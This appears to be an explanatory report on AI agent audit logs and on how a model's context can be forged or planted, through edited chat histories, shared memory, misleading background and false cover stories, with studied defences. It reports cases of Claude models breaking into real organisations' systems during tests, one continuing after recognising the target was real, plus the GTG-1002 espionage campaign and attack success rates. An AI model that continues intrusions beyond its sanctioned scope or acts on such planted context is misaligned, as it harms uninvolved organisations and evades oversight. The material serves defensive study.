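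The format also requires each record to state whether the software wrote it before, during or after the action. The software must record a refusal beforehand, because an entry written afterwards can't prove that a check stopped anything. For high-risk systems, the draft requires the software to record the authorisation decision before every action that changes something outside the agent. These rules help only if the stated timing is true. Harness code could send an email first and then write an entry marked "before", and the hash chain would still verify. An investigator could expose this by comparing the time an outside party received the entry with the time in the gateway's delivery log.

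### Law, standards and drafts

The EU's AI Act requires logs for the systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as sorting job applicants, and systems in certain regulated products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The document agent would probably not be high-risk, but an agent that ranked the firm's job applicants would be. Three provisions matter most for logging:

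- **Article 12** requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works in use.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for a period suited to the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless other law provides otherwise.
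- **Article 26(6)** sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, again for logs under its control.

None of these provisions mentions hash chains, signatures or witnesses. The Act's general cybersecurity requirements may call for some protection of the log, but an operator could meet the wording of Article 12 with a plain text file. Article 12 lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. It sets no deadline for reading the log.

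These duties don't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them, according to Zhao, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. Sharif's draft, though dated 19 August 2026, still gives August 2026 as the start date. It also says that Article 12(2) requires logging to follow recognised standards. The European Commission's 2021 proposal included that requirement, but the final Article 12 does not.

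Sharif compares the format with two documents from formal standards bodies: ISO/IEC 24970, which covers logging by AI systems, and prEN 18229-1, whose prefix marks it as a draft European standard. Companies don't have to follow such standards, but if the Commission cites a European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers.

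The IETF's drafts have less authority. Anyone may submit one, and it expires after six months unless someone renews or replaces it. Sharif's is an individual draft. An IETF working group has adopted the draft on agent authentication by Kasselman and colleagues, but Zhao notes that it creates no legal duty either. Its requirements bind only people who choose to implement it.

| Document | Kind | Tamper evidence |
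|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) | Law, with duties that start in 2027 and 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Draft on agent authentication | IETF working-group draft | Required |
| *Agent Audit Trail* | Individual draft, expires in February 2027 | Hash chain required, signatures optional |

A log with only Sharif's mandatory fields would have a hash chain but no signatures or outside timestamps, so an operator could rewrite the log and recompute every hash.

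Customers may ask for more than the law requires. Kuan, who hopes to sell a witness service for halo-record, told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires tamper-evident logs, and that insurers are starting to ask about them.

### Erasing personal data from a permanent log

An agent's log will usually contain personal data, such as the names and addresses of the people it writes to. Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions include data that an organisation must keep by law or needs for a legal claim. An erasure request therefore doesn't automatically override the six-month minimum, but the firm can't keep everything forever just because its log is append-only.

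Deleting a whole record would break the hash chain. The usual solution, much like the one in aiAuthZ, is to chain a fingerprint of the content and keep the content itself where the firm can delete it without affecting the chain:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ H(content_i)).

Sharif's format likewise stores hashes of the agent's inputs and outputs. It also defines a *tombstone*, an entry that replaces deleted content while preserving the chain.

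But a plain fingerprint can identify someone if the content is easy to guess. Suppose the log contains H(`press@example.net`) in place of the address. Anyone who suspects that the agent wrote to the press can hash that address and compare the result with the log. If the log contains a hashed phone number, they can try every possible number. UK mobile numbers consist of 07 and nine more digits, so there are at most a billion, and a computer that makes ten million guesses a second would try them all in 100 seconds. For this reason, the EU's data protection authorities advised in 2014 that hashing personal data doesn't by itself make it anonymous.

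The firm can prevent such guessing by joining a long random value, r, to the content before hashing it:

H(r ‖ content).

The firm uses a new r for each item and stores it with the content, not in the log. An auditor who receives the content and r can check the fingerprint. To erase the item, the firm deletes both, along with any backups. If r is 128 bits long, someone who guesses the right address would still have to try up to 2¹²⁸ values of r to confirm it, which is impossible in practice.

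The input hashes in Sharif's format are plain SHA-256, so they don't protect a short input such as a phone number. The redacted summaries in halo-record can also reveal too much. The package looks for common formats of secrets and personal data, such as card numbers, so it can miss a sentence about a client's illness.

An investigator also needs the content, because a fingerprint can only confirm that the agent read a document the firm still has. The firm therefore has to keep the content long enough for incidents to be discovered, which took up to 12 weeks in the Australian case.

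Erasure can also limit an audit. Once the firm deletes the recipient of a March email and its random value, an auditor can no longer check that email against the approved grant, and the verdict under Zhao's rule becomes "undecidable". The firm should therefore compare the March deliveries with the grants before the deletion date and keep the result.

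## How a model's context can be constructed

An auditor who doubts the harness's record of an email can compare it with the mail gateway's. The document agent has no second record to check when it decides whether to send a file. It has only its context, and people and other programs wrote nearly all of that. In a *constructed context*, someone has planted or arranged content so that the model acts on a misleading account.

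### Why a model cannot check its own situation

A language model keeps no memory between calls. A conversation continues only because a program stores the earlier turns and resends them with each request. The model receives its own earlier replies as text and has no copy to compare them with. If someone has changed a reply, the model can detect this only if the change conflicts with something else in the context.

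Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, write the context at step t as

c_t = (p_t, d_t, k, h_t),

where p_t is the user's prompt, d_t is outside data such as web pages and tool results, k is fixed background knowledge, and h_t is the stored history. The model, M, turns the context into a probability for each possible action a:

P(a | c_t) = M(c_t).

The right-hand side includes the context but not the events it describes. Suppose the context contains a line recording that a user approved sending a file to the press. If nobody approved it and someone forged the line, the context would be the same as if the approval were real, so the model's probabilities would be the same too, however capable the model is. Zhao's auditor faces the same problem, because one log fits two different histories.

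The agent could look up the approval in the grant log, but a tool would return the answer as more text in the context. If the forger also controls that tool, the forger can make it return the entry the log would contain if the approval were real. The forged and genuine contexts then still match, however many lookups the agent makes.

Few forgers control that much. They also make mistakes, and a model may notice a date that doesn't fit or a file that shouldn't exist. But noticing such mistakes depends on the parts the forger didn't alter, and the model can't tell from the context which parts those are.

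| Part of the context | Who may be able to write to it |
|---|---|
| Stored history | the harness, whoever runs the storage, and the user if the user's own device keeps the history |
| Long-term memory | the agent, and through it anyone whose messages it saves; the database's administrators |
| Retrieved documents and tool results | authors of the documents and web pages; whoever runs the tool |
| Instructions | the operator and the user |

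### Forged conversations on public websites

Large chat services keep conversations on their own servers, where users can't edit them. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) examined 17 plugins that smaller organisations use to add an AI chatbot to a website. They found these plugins on 10,417 sites in August 2024.

Most of the plugins use HTTP, which treats each request as separate, so they have to store the conversation somewhere. Eight of the 17, installed on about 8,000 sites, had the visitor's browser send some or all of the history back with each new message. None of the eight checked that the history was genuine, so a visitor could forge the chatbot's earlier replies. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add system messages, which models are trained to prioritize over user messages.

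Kaya and colleagues tried to extract the chatbot's system prompt on 300 live sites that used the most popular plugin. A plain request worked on 1% of the sites, a forged system message on 56%, and a forged chatbot reply on 55%. They then built a copy of such a chatbot and tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The table gives success rates for the five OpenAI models, which accept extra system messages. Each figure comes from 50 runs.

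| Attacker's aim | Chatbot's system prompt | Forged system message | Forged chatbot reply | Ordinary message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | lax | 54% | 34% | 12% |
| Reveal the system prompt | strict | 60% | 26% | 0% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | lax | 98% | 52% | 0% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | strict | 62% | 22% | 0% |
| Get the chatbot to write code | strict, bans coding | 24% | 0% | 0% |
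| Misuse a notification tool | lax | 30% | 4% | 2% |
| Misuse a notification tool | strict | 40% | 34% | 0% |
| Misuse a notification tool | strict, bans coding | 60% | 36% | 2% |

Kaya and colleagues found that forging the history made attacks three to eight times as effective overall. Stricter system prompts helped against requests for code but not against tool misuse, which even rose as the prompts got stricter. That rise may be chance, since most of the models either nearly always resisted or nearly always failed. Genuine history isn't a sufficient defence either, because the three Google models misused the tool in every run, whatever the system prompt, when the attacker sent only an ordinary message.

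The notification tool let the model choose the channel and topic of a message to the company's staff. Code that accepted only the channel and topics the owner had configured would have refused the forged requests. No such rule helps against a visitor who wants free programming work, because the chatbot's answer is the product, so the owner can only cap how many answers a visitor gets.

The owners' records were also misleading. All eight plugins' dashboards omitted the forged messages and displayed the chatbot's original greeting even if the visitor had replaced it. For three of the plugins, the owner could find the forged messages in the model provider's log, which is another reason to keep a second record.

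Kaya and colleagues reported this to the developers in October 2024. By December, the most popular plugin had moved message handling to its server. The developer of the second most popular plugin replied that some uses depend on being able to modify messages, and added a warning to the plugin's log. Moving the history to a server removes the visitor's access to it, but whoever runs the server can still change it.

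### Memory that many people can write to

ElizaOS is a framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency and post on social media. When Patlan and colleagues studied it, ElizaOS stored the conversations of all users on all platforms in one database and fed them back into the model's context. Anyone who could message an agent on Discord could therefore write to the memory it used to serve someone else on X. In a demonstration with test currency, the researchers entered text on Discord that led the agent to send transfers requested on X to the researchers' own address. ElizaOS also keeps wallet keys away from the model, which protects the keys but doesn't prevent the model from requesting the wrong transfer.

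The researchers then built a benchmark with 135 multi-step tasks and 564 attacks, and placed the same core text either in tool results or in memory. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, the strongest of the four models they tested, attacks through tool results almost never succeeded, while attacks through memory succeeded 55.1% of the time. Telling the model to seek confirmation before any transaction greatly reduced the success of attacks through tool results, but not of attacks through memory.

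Patlan and colleagues think models trust what they take to be their own past. The test encouraged this trust by introducing the planted text as a summary of the agent's earlier plans and actions. A real harness that retrieves memories would probably introduce them similarly.

Training helped more than instructions did. After the researchers trained Qwen-2.5-14B on examples of such attacks, the attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time, down from 85.1%. These tests used 31 single-step tasks, so they don't show how well the training would hold up over a long job.

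Some agents keep no memory between sessions but still store a plan for the current task. *Context manipulation attacks* (Patlan, Hebbar and colleagues, 2025) tested two web-browsing agents against attackers who could change only this stored context, not the user's request, the system prompt or any web page. Changes to the plan succeeded up to three times as often as comparable text on a web page. One of the agents, Agent-E, has a separate planner that compares each step with the user's goal. It usually rejected steps unrelated to the task, but steps that seemed to follow from the task were harder to reject. In attacks on private data, linking the planted steps to the user's goal raised the success rate by 17.7%.

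A wallet service could have checked the recipient of each redirected transfer against the address in the user's own request, or accepted only addresses the user had registered. Without a rule like this, the service permits the transfer like any other. The blockchain then records it accurately, and nobody can later alter the entry or reverse the payment. The entry contains the address that received the money, but not the one the user asked for.

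### Plausible background

Text can mislead a model without giving it any orders. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, studied personal agents that choose which memories to put in the context by how closely they resemble the user's request. The agent turns the request and each memory into lists of numbers, q and v, and ranks the memories by

S(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖),

which is highest when the two lists point in the same direction. This score doesn't depend on who supplied the memory or whether it is true.

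A malicious user can mention a fictional project or job in ordinary conversation, then make a harmful request that fits it. The agent retrieves the earlier remarks, so the request looks like part of legitimate work. Agents without memory complied with 3.1% of harmful requests, while agents with planted memories complied with about 20% on average. A filter that looks for hidden instructions would find none, because each planted remark is harmless by itself.

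A stored memory can cause harm even when it is true. For example, an agent that has stored that its user is impatient may choose less careful settings for an unrelated professional task. In tests of this problem, the failure rate rose from 5.1% without memory to more than 50% with it.

Zhang and colleagues built a small filter that checks which memories suit a request before any enter the context. In one agent running on GPT-4o-mini, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%. But the filter doesn't check whether memories are true, so a false one that suits the request could still enter the context.

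An attacker may not need to plant the background at all. Han, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ContextLure*, gave an attacker read-only access to a genuine conversation. The attacker could then cite something true from it, such as a transfer that had failed, as the reason for an unauthorised action. On AgentDojo, the share of successful attacks rose from 20.3% with the benchmark's own attack to 33.8%. (The paper's abstract gives 67.4%, but in the results table that is the share of users' own tasks completed under attack.)

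The true details explain only part of the attack's success. An earlier method that didn't use them reached 32.3% on the same test. In a separate comparison, the full attack succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 38.0% without the details and 29.5% without the persuasive rewriting. Keeping an agent's conversations private still matters, because anyone who can read them gains some material for attacking the agent.

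Labels that track who wrote each piece of data would mark the attacker's message as untrusted, but they wouldn't show whether the failed transfer justified a new one. Han and colleagues argue that this requires a separate rule on actions. The document agent's mail gateway applies such a rule when it refuses to send mail to an unapproved recipient, whatever the agent's reason for writing to them. The gateway can't prevent harm that lies in the answer itself, as with many of the requests in the memory study, because there is no action to refuse.

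### When the author is entitled to write

In most of these cases, someone wrote to a place they weren't allowed to write to. Suppose instead that a partner at the firm falsely tells the document agent that outside counsel has agreed to review the notes on her fees, and asks it to send them. The partner is allowed to instruct the agent, so the request passes any check on its source. Counsel is a permitted recipient, the partner can approve the grant, and the logs are consistent about what was sent. The email follows all of the firm's rules, and the only thing wrong is the partner's false statement in the agent's context.

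The operator has even more freedom, because it can use the system prompt to tell the agent what kind of organisation the agent works for. Neither the partner nor the operator needs to exploit a confused deputy, since both already have authority over the agent.

One example is an espionage campaign from 2025, which Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions and estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

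The attackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were doing defensive testing. Their software also divided each intrusion into small technical tasks that looked legitimate in isolation and passed them to separate Claude agents. The cover story gave the agents a reason for the tasks, and dividing the work kept each agent from seeing the wider plan, which might have contradicted that story. The division can't fully explain why the deception worked, because the attackers also used Claude to coordinate the tasks, according to the report, and a coordinating agent would presumably have had more of the plan in its context.

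How much weight should a model give to a claim like "we are testing our client's defences"? In terms of odds,

odds of honesty after the claim = odds before × P(claim | honest) / P(claim | attacker).

If attackers make the claim as often as honest testers do, the fraction is 1 and the claim doesn't change the odds that the person is honest. Anyone can make the claim, so it should carry little weight without supporting evidence. But a model that ignores such claims will also refuse people who are telling the truth, as Hugging Face's investigators found when commercial models declined to help them analyse the July 2026 attack.

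Rules in the harness would not have stopped GTG-1002, because the attackers ran the harness. Human approval didn't help either, because the people who approved the move from scouting to attack and the use of stolen credentials were the attackers. The records closest to the operation also belonged to them, including Claude's detailed notes on each intrusion.

The targets and Anthropic had controls that the group couldn't rewrite. A target's database could refuse anything outside a stolen credential's scope, but within that scope a thief's query looked like the owner's. If the database logged the query, the entry would correctly name the account but wouldn't show that someone else was using it. Anthropic had a record of the model traffic across many sessions, where the pattern was visible even if each task looked harmless. It says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and at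 its peak Claude was making several requests a second. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over the next ten days.

### When the author is wrong

The people who write the context may also believe it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve hidden text. In every case, the prompt said that the environment was a simulation and that the model had no internet access. The prompt set no limits on where the model could look.

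Internet access was in fact open. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations.

| Model | What it reached | How it dealt with signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | A real company with the fictional target's name; credentials and several hundred rows of data | Recognised in every run that the system was real, and continued |
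| Claude Mythos 5, one run | A public software registry; the malicious package it uploaded ran on 15 real systems | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided it was simulated |
| An internal research model, one run | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Mythos 5 reasoned early on that uploading the package would be a real attack, and "NOT okay", if the internet was real. It had evidence that the internet was real, but it didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for its secure connections, and it took the date, 2026, as proof that someone had staged the environment. Once a model believes that its surroundings are a simulation, it can explain away true evidence as part of the simulation. A forged lookup result can support a false context, and a model can also dismiss a true result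 because it might be forged.

A false belief doesn't explain all of the Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic says that models which recognised a real system kept going because they assumed it was part of the challenge, but it describes that reasoning in only two of the four Opus 4.7 runs. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, which fits the other two models better than Opus 4.7. The newest model behaved best, but even it had broken into a company's application before it stopped. Anthropic cautions against drawing conclusions from three isolated incidents.

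The sentence about internet access described a restriction that nobody had enforced. A block at the network exit would have made the sentence true and kept all six runs away from real systems, whatever the models believed. Anthropic thinks that a prompt stating which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That statement would have been worth adding, but nothing outside the prompt would have enforced it.

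The network was open, and later checks did not block the actions. The registry accepted the package from a registered account and removed it after about an hour. Mythos 5 obtained credentials from one of the 15 systems, which belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them.

The transcripts recorded what the models did and much of their reasoning. Nobody had altered them, so a hash chain would have added nothing. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic began its review only on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had identified all three incidents by the next day. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

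## Authenticating the context, and what that cannot establish

A model can't detect whether someone has rewritten its history, but the harness can, because it handled the history before the change. Suppose the document agent's stored conversation includes the statement that outside counsel has not asked for the notes on her fees, and overnight someone with database access deletes the word "not". If the harness kept a fingerprint of yesterday's conversation, it can detect the change before the model reads the altered text.

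### Checking the history before each turn

Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, a preprint by three independent researchers, describe a defence that works this way:

1. At the end of turn t, the harness computes d_t = H(history_t), the fingerprint or *digest* of the whole stored conversation, and saves it.
2. Before the next turn, it reads the history from storage and computes the digest again.
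3. If the result differs from d_t, the harness discards the altered history, restores the last version that matched, and logs the event.
4. It then checks every document and tool result it is about to insert. Each needs a record of its source, role and time that matches a list of expected sources. A web page that poses as a system message fails because its role is wrong. The harness again returns to the last clean state.

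Another filter searches the current prompt for wording meant to override earlier instructions. This defence checks sources before the model reads anything, whereas FIDES and similar systems check them when the agent is about to act.

The digest must be stored where the attacker cannot change it. In 20 test runs, the attacker altered the history and replaced the digest with one computed from the altered version. The check detected none of these changes. A hash chain has the same weakness if no outside party holds a checkpoint.

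### Old states that are still genuine

An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without forging anything, by restoring an old version of a file the agent relies on. Suppose an organisation's agent reads a file that lists which code-review service it may use. The first version approves an outside vendor, and the second withdraws that approval for confidential code. An attacker who controls the computer stops the agent, restores the first version and restarts the agent, which then sends confidential code to the vendor. The old file contains nothing suspicious, and any signature on it is still valid. If the digest is on the same disk, the attacker can restore the old digest too.

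Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANTAGENT*, address this by keeping the digests on other machines, in an append-only ledger. Their digest covers the descriptions of the agent's tools, its standing instructions, the transcript and its protected notes. Before each user query, a component called the Context Guard computes the digest of the state it is about to use and sends the ledger a new random number, n. The ledger replies with a signed statement,

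Sign(ℓ, t, h_t, n),

where ℓ identifies this agent's ledger, t is the number of the latest step and h_t is the digest recorded for it. An attacker can't replay an old reply, because it would contain the wrong n. The agent continues only if the step and the digest both match. After the query, the guard records the next digest in the ledger before it saves the new state locally.

Jin and colleagues tested the restored-file attack ten times on each of several systems. The unprotected agent sent the code to the vendor every time. So did an agent that signs each memory entry, because the old entries had valid signatures. Four of the five existing defences failed in all ten trials, and the fifth failed in seven. ElephantAgent stopped the attack in all ten. It also stopped ten attacks in which a supplier changed a tool's description after the user had approved the tool, and 140 attacks on the guard,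 the ledger or the saved records.

After Jin and colleagues removed the effect of variation in the model's speed, ElephantAgent added 2% to 7% to the running time on five coding tasks, or 0.6 to 1 second per run. The agent stops working if it can't reach the ledger.

These results hold only if the user who approves the first set of tools and memory is honest and no attacker controls the model or the connection to it. The guard and the ledger run in *trusted execution environments*, which a processor isolates from the rest of the computer, including its administrator. That isolation must hold, and all text must pass through the guard before it reaches the model. Anderson required that a reference monitor be open to complete analysis, which is hard for the guard because it has about 12,000 lines of code.

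The digest also leaves out ordinary working files. Jin and colleagues had the attacker rewrite a saved copy of a software advisory to include a planted notice. In all ten trials, the digest check passed, the agent read the file, and the notice entered the transcript as a normal tool result. The ledger then recorded the transcript, including the notice, as valid.

For such cases, ElephantAgent lets an auditor read the recorded history, find the first bad step and restore the state before it. GPT-6 Astra, acting as the auditor, found the right step every time, but each history had only five steps and one planted notice. Restoring the earlier state removes the notice from the agent's memory, but it can't retract anything the agent has already sent.

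### The coverage theorem

Giovanny and colleagues divide the context into stored history, inserted content and the current prompt. They assign each attack to the part that the attacker must be able to change for it to work. Their theorem covers attacks that make a single change to a single part in one turn, and it makes three claims:

- The digest check detects every change to stored history and never flags unchanged history.
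- The source check detects forged inserted content and never flags genuine content.
- Every attack of this kind belongs to one of the three parts, so one of the three checks applies to it.

The first claim follows from the properties of the hash function. The comparison doesn't involve the model, so the result is the same for every model. The proof assumes that the attacker can't replace the saved digest.

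The third claim is true by definition, as Giovanny and colleagues acknowledge. The three parts make up the whole context, and the researchers sort attacks by part.

The second claim is also nearly true by definition. The theorem is stated for all attacks through inserted content, but its proof shows only that the check catches forgeries visible in the source record. If an attacker takes over a website on the approved list, its pages arrive with correct records and pass the check. The theorem doesn't establish how many forgeries the check would catch in practice.

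Giovanny and colleagues also argue that no check outside the model can detect every instruction override without also flagging legitimate instructions. They call this claim informal and say they haven't proved it. They imagine two differently worded prompts that have the same effect on the model. In their view, a detector that doesn't run the model can't tell the prompts apart, and one that does run it is exposed to the attack.

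The first half of that argument is weak. A program can easily distinguish two prompts with different wording, and it doesn't need to distinguish them if they have the same effect. A better argument starts from two identical prompts. When a partner writes "Counsel has agreed to review the notes, so send them", the instruction is legitimate if counsel agreed and deceptive if she didn't. The words and the sender are the same in both cases, so a check based only on those must give the same result.

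### Results from 3,249 sessions

To test the defence, Giovanny and colleagues tried to make models accept false statements, such as 1 + 1 = 1, in 3,249 sessions. They used Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-5.4 Mini, each from a different model family. Most sessions had fifteen turns, with the false statement introduced at the fifth. In some sessions, the attacker changed the stored history. In others, the attacker put the statement in a forged document or ordered the model to treat it as true.

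The digest check caught all 126 changes to stored history with Gemini and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It raised no false alarms in 600 sessions with unchanged history. Given the proof, these results mainly confirm that the code works.

Comparing several defences on the same material is more informative. The gates in the last row remove or refuse inserted text presented as instructions.

| Defence | Changes to history caught | Override orders caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
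|---|---|---|---|
| Digest checks | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Four classic pattern filters | 10% | 100% | 35% to 50% |
| Two gates for inserted instructions | not tested | 100% | 0% |

The filters flagged harmless sessions because they search for phrases such as "peer-reviewed", which also appear in ordinary conversation. Each filter was tested on only 20 harmless sessions, so the true false-positive rates could be anywhere from about 18% to 70%.

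With either gate in place, Gemini never accepted the false claim when the order had its original wording. Giovanny and colleagues then removed the brackets and commands and stated the claim as an accepted fact, after confirming that the new wording triggered neither gate. Gemini accepted the reworded claim in 49.5% of turns with one gate and 47.7% with the other, compared with 48.6% with no defence. So the gates, which are supposed to judge text by its source, depended in practice on its phrasing. This was an exploratory test on one model, with 20 sessions per condition.

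Detecting a changed history also prevented few errors in these tests, because the models rarely accepted the altered text. Without the digest check, Gemini accepted the false claim in 0.1% of turns after one kind of change and 3.6% after another; with the check, the rates were 0% and 0.4%. GLM's rate after the first kind of change was 2.5% without the check and 2.7% with it. The check probably matters more for agents that act on their history, such as the trading agents that Patlan and colleagues misled with planted memories.

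Turns took a median of 11.6% longer with Gemini and 13.8% longer with GLM when the defence was on, which missed the target of less than 5%. With GLM, this added 3.3 seconds per turn. Computing a digest takes microseconds, so most of the added time probably came from something else, such as variation in the providers' response times.

### Authentic text that misleads

A matching digest shows that the text is the same as when the harness stored it. If the partner falsely told the agent on Monday that counsel had agreed to review the notes, the check on Tuesday will still confirm that the history is intact. Giovanny and colleagues state this limit as a lemma and prove it by noting that a digest depends on the bytes, not on whether the text is true. Honest errors pass as easily as lies, so the mistaken statement in Claude's prompt that it had no internet access would have passed a digest check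 in every run.

Knowing who wrote the false statement can still be useful. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) proposes binding each stored context to a named person or agent and using a hash chain to link each change to the authorised operation that made it. At the firm, an investigator could then trace the sentence about counsel to the partner's account, but the model would still have received the same sentence.

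Several true statements can also mislead when they appear together. Suppose the agent's memory contains three notes, each from a genuine source:

- Counsel's office called on Monday about her fees.
- The managing partner wants the dispute settled this week.
- In a dispute last year, the firm settled after it shared its notes.

An agent might infer that it should send the notes to counsel, although nobody has asked it to. Every note passes the digest and source checks, and none contains an instruction.

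Giovanny and colleagues built attacks from fragments of this kind, none of which would mislead the model on its own. No check flagged anything in any of the 120 sessions, some of which used forged reasoning instead of scattered fragments. Gemini accepted the false claim in 19.5% of turns with three fragments, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM accepted it in 17.7% of turns with six. Forged reasoning didn't persuade either model. The researchers had set 50% as the threshold for a strong effect, and no combination reached it, but they cite another study in which six fragments succeeded 77.1% of the time and two fragments 43.8%.

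A monitor could look at the whole sequence instead of each fragment. But harmless conversations can follow the same pattern. Giovanny and colleagues cite a detector that did well in testing but flagged nearly all such conversations in realistic use. For the fee notes, the firm could more easily require a person to approve the attachment.

All these defences also depend on the honesty of whoever runs them. Giovanny and colleagues exclude an attacker who controls the program that stores the digests, and Jin and colleagues assume an honest user. An operator who wants to deceive the agent can write a false system prompt, approve it as the initial state and record its digest in the ledger. Every later check will then succeed. If an outsider corrects the false prompt, the guard will treat the correction as tampering and stop the agent.

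### What a provider lets its clients write

The model's provider is outside the operator's control and can restrict what the operator sends, but by default it has little to check a request against. According to Anthropic's API reference, the developer's software supplies the earlier turns of the conversation, including those attributed to Claude.

A provider can instead keep the conversation history on its own servers, as large chat services do, so that a client can't edit earlier turns. A client can still start a new conversation and describe events that never happened. Users must also trust the provider not to change what it stores.

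Anthropic has added narrower restrictions for developers. Claude's chain of thought comes in *thinking blocks*, which the client sends back when it continues the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, each block contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the API uses to verify that Claude produced the block. A client can't write new reasoning for Claude or alter the original. When the visible text is blank, which is the default on many models, the API ignores anything the client writes there.

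A client could still change the conversation around a genuine block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check that prevents this. The API now compares the system prompt, tools and earlier messages with those that produced the block, and returns an error if they differ. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. On Claude Opus 5.5 and several other models, it applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026.

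The check is meant to protect Anthropic from clients who might use Claude for *distillation*, which is training one model on the output of another. A client could edit the conversation before a thinking block to get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning, then train a model on it. The check makes this harder, but it wasn't designed to protect Claude from being deceived or to protect an operator's customers.

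Claude 4.6 and later models also reject requests in which the client has written the beginning of Claude's next answer. Earlier models continued from that text. Developers used this for harmless purposes, such as making Claude answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter, but a client could also begin Claude's answer with agreement to a request that Claude would otherwise refuse.

| Restriction | What the client can no longer do | What the client can still do |
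|---|---|---|
| Provider stores the conversation | Edit earlier turns | Start a new one with a false account |
| Signed reasoning | Invent or alter Claude's reasoning | Write the visible text of Claude's earlier answers |
| Check on the text before the reasoning | Reuse genuine reasoning in an edited conversation | Leave the reasoning out, or let the API drop it |
| No client-written start to the next answer | Begin Claude's answer | Supply complete earlier answers |

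The third restriction leaves a large gap, because a forger who doesn't need Claude's real reasoning can still write a false history. Outside tool use, a client doesn't have to return thinking blocks, and the API has nothing to verify in an earlier answer without one. Developers can also choose to have the API remove a block that fails the check and continue.

The check can also interfere with legitimate edits by a developer's software. If the software removes a planted instruction from an earlier turn, any reasoning that followed the instruction will fail the check, just as it would if the software had added the instruction. Anthropic acknowledges that editing earlier turns has legitimate uses, such as shortening a long conversation, and offers other methods for some of them.

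### Evidence about a dishonest operator

Suppose a client of the law firm suspects that the firm deceives its own agent and then presents the results as the agent's independent work. The firm controls both the context and the agent log, so the client needs evidence from a source the firm does not control.

The model's provider receives the whole context, including any false system prompt or invented turns. If the provider keeps a copy, an investigator can compare it with the context the firm disclosed. The provider may also hold the only readable copy of the model's reasoning. With Claude, the firm's log can contain at most a summary written by another model and the encrypted original, which only Anthropic's servers can decrypt.

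The investigator then has to trust the provider to keep the records, produce them and leave them unchanged. *VCT* (2026) describes a way to reduce that reliance, using transcripts that users can verify without trusting the server. It links each question and answer in a hash chain and combines an account's conversations in Merkle trees. A user's phone and laptop may hold different histories because they haven't yet synchronised, and the design has to distinguish this from a server showing the user different histories.

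But even an accurate copy shows only what the firm told the model. A provider can't tell from the transcript whether counsel agreed to review the notes. A firm that runs an open model on its own machines leaves no record with a provider.

**Hardware attestation** could show which harness the firm ran. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software loaded into a trusted execution environment and signs it with a key that the firm doesn't have. The client can compare the fingerprint with that of a published harness whose code logs every request and adds no false turns. The client also sends a random number that the signed reply must include, so the firm can't reuse an old reply.

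ElephantAgent instead uses attestation so that its guard can check the ledger's hardware before trusting it. The ledger identifies the guard by a secret label. Neither check is meant to provide assurance to a suspicious client, which would have to verify the harness directly or have someone it trusts do so.

The firm could also show the client an attested harness and send its emails from another. To prevent this, the mail service would have to give its credential only to software that passes attestation. Jin and colleagues recommend releasing their system's keys this way in production, although they loaded the keys locally in their tests.

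Even with attestation, the client must trust the processor's maker, the physical security of the machine and the people who reviewed the harness's code. Attestation also doesn't guarantee that the inputs are true. If the published fingerprint covers the system prompt, the client can read the prompt and know that the firm hasn't changed it. But the partner could still type a false sentence into the attested harness, which would record it as typed.

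**The person the claim is about** can sometimes confirm it. If the partner says counsel has agreed to review the notes, the mail gateway could hold the email until counsel sends a signed confirmation. The gateway has to check the signature itself, because a dishonest operator could make the harness report an invalid signature as valid.

A similar check could have tested the cover story of GTG-1002, the group that told Claude it was doing defensive work for security firms. A provider could require anyone who wants help testing a company's systems to first publish a code on that company's website, which normally takes the owner's cooperation. Certificate authorities do something similar before issuing a certificate. However, the provider would first have to recognise that the small tasks it received were part of an intrusion.

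Someone also has to establish that the signing key is counsel's and that nobody has stolen it. Counsel may misunderstand what she is confirming, or help the partner with the deception. And she can confirm only what she knows, which includes whether she agreed to review the notes but not whether the firm's other partners would allow her to see them.
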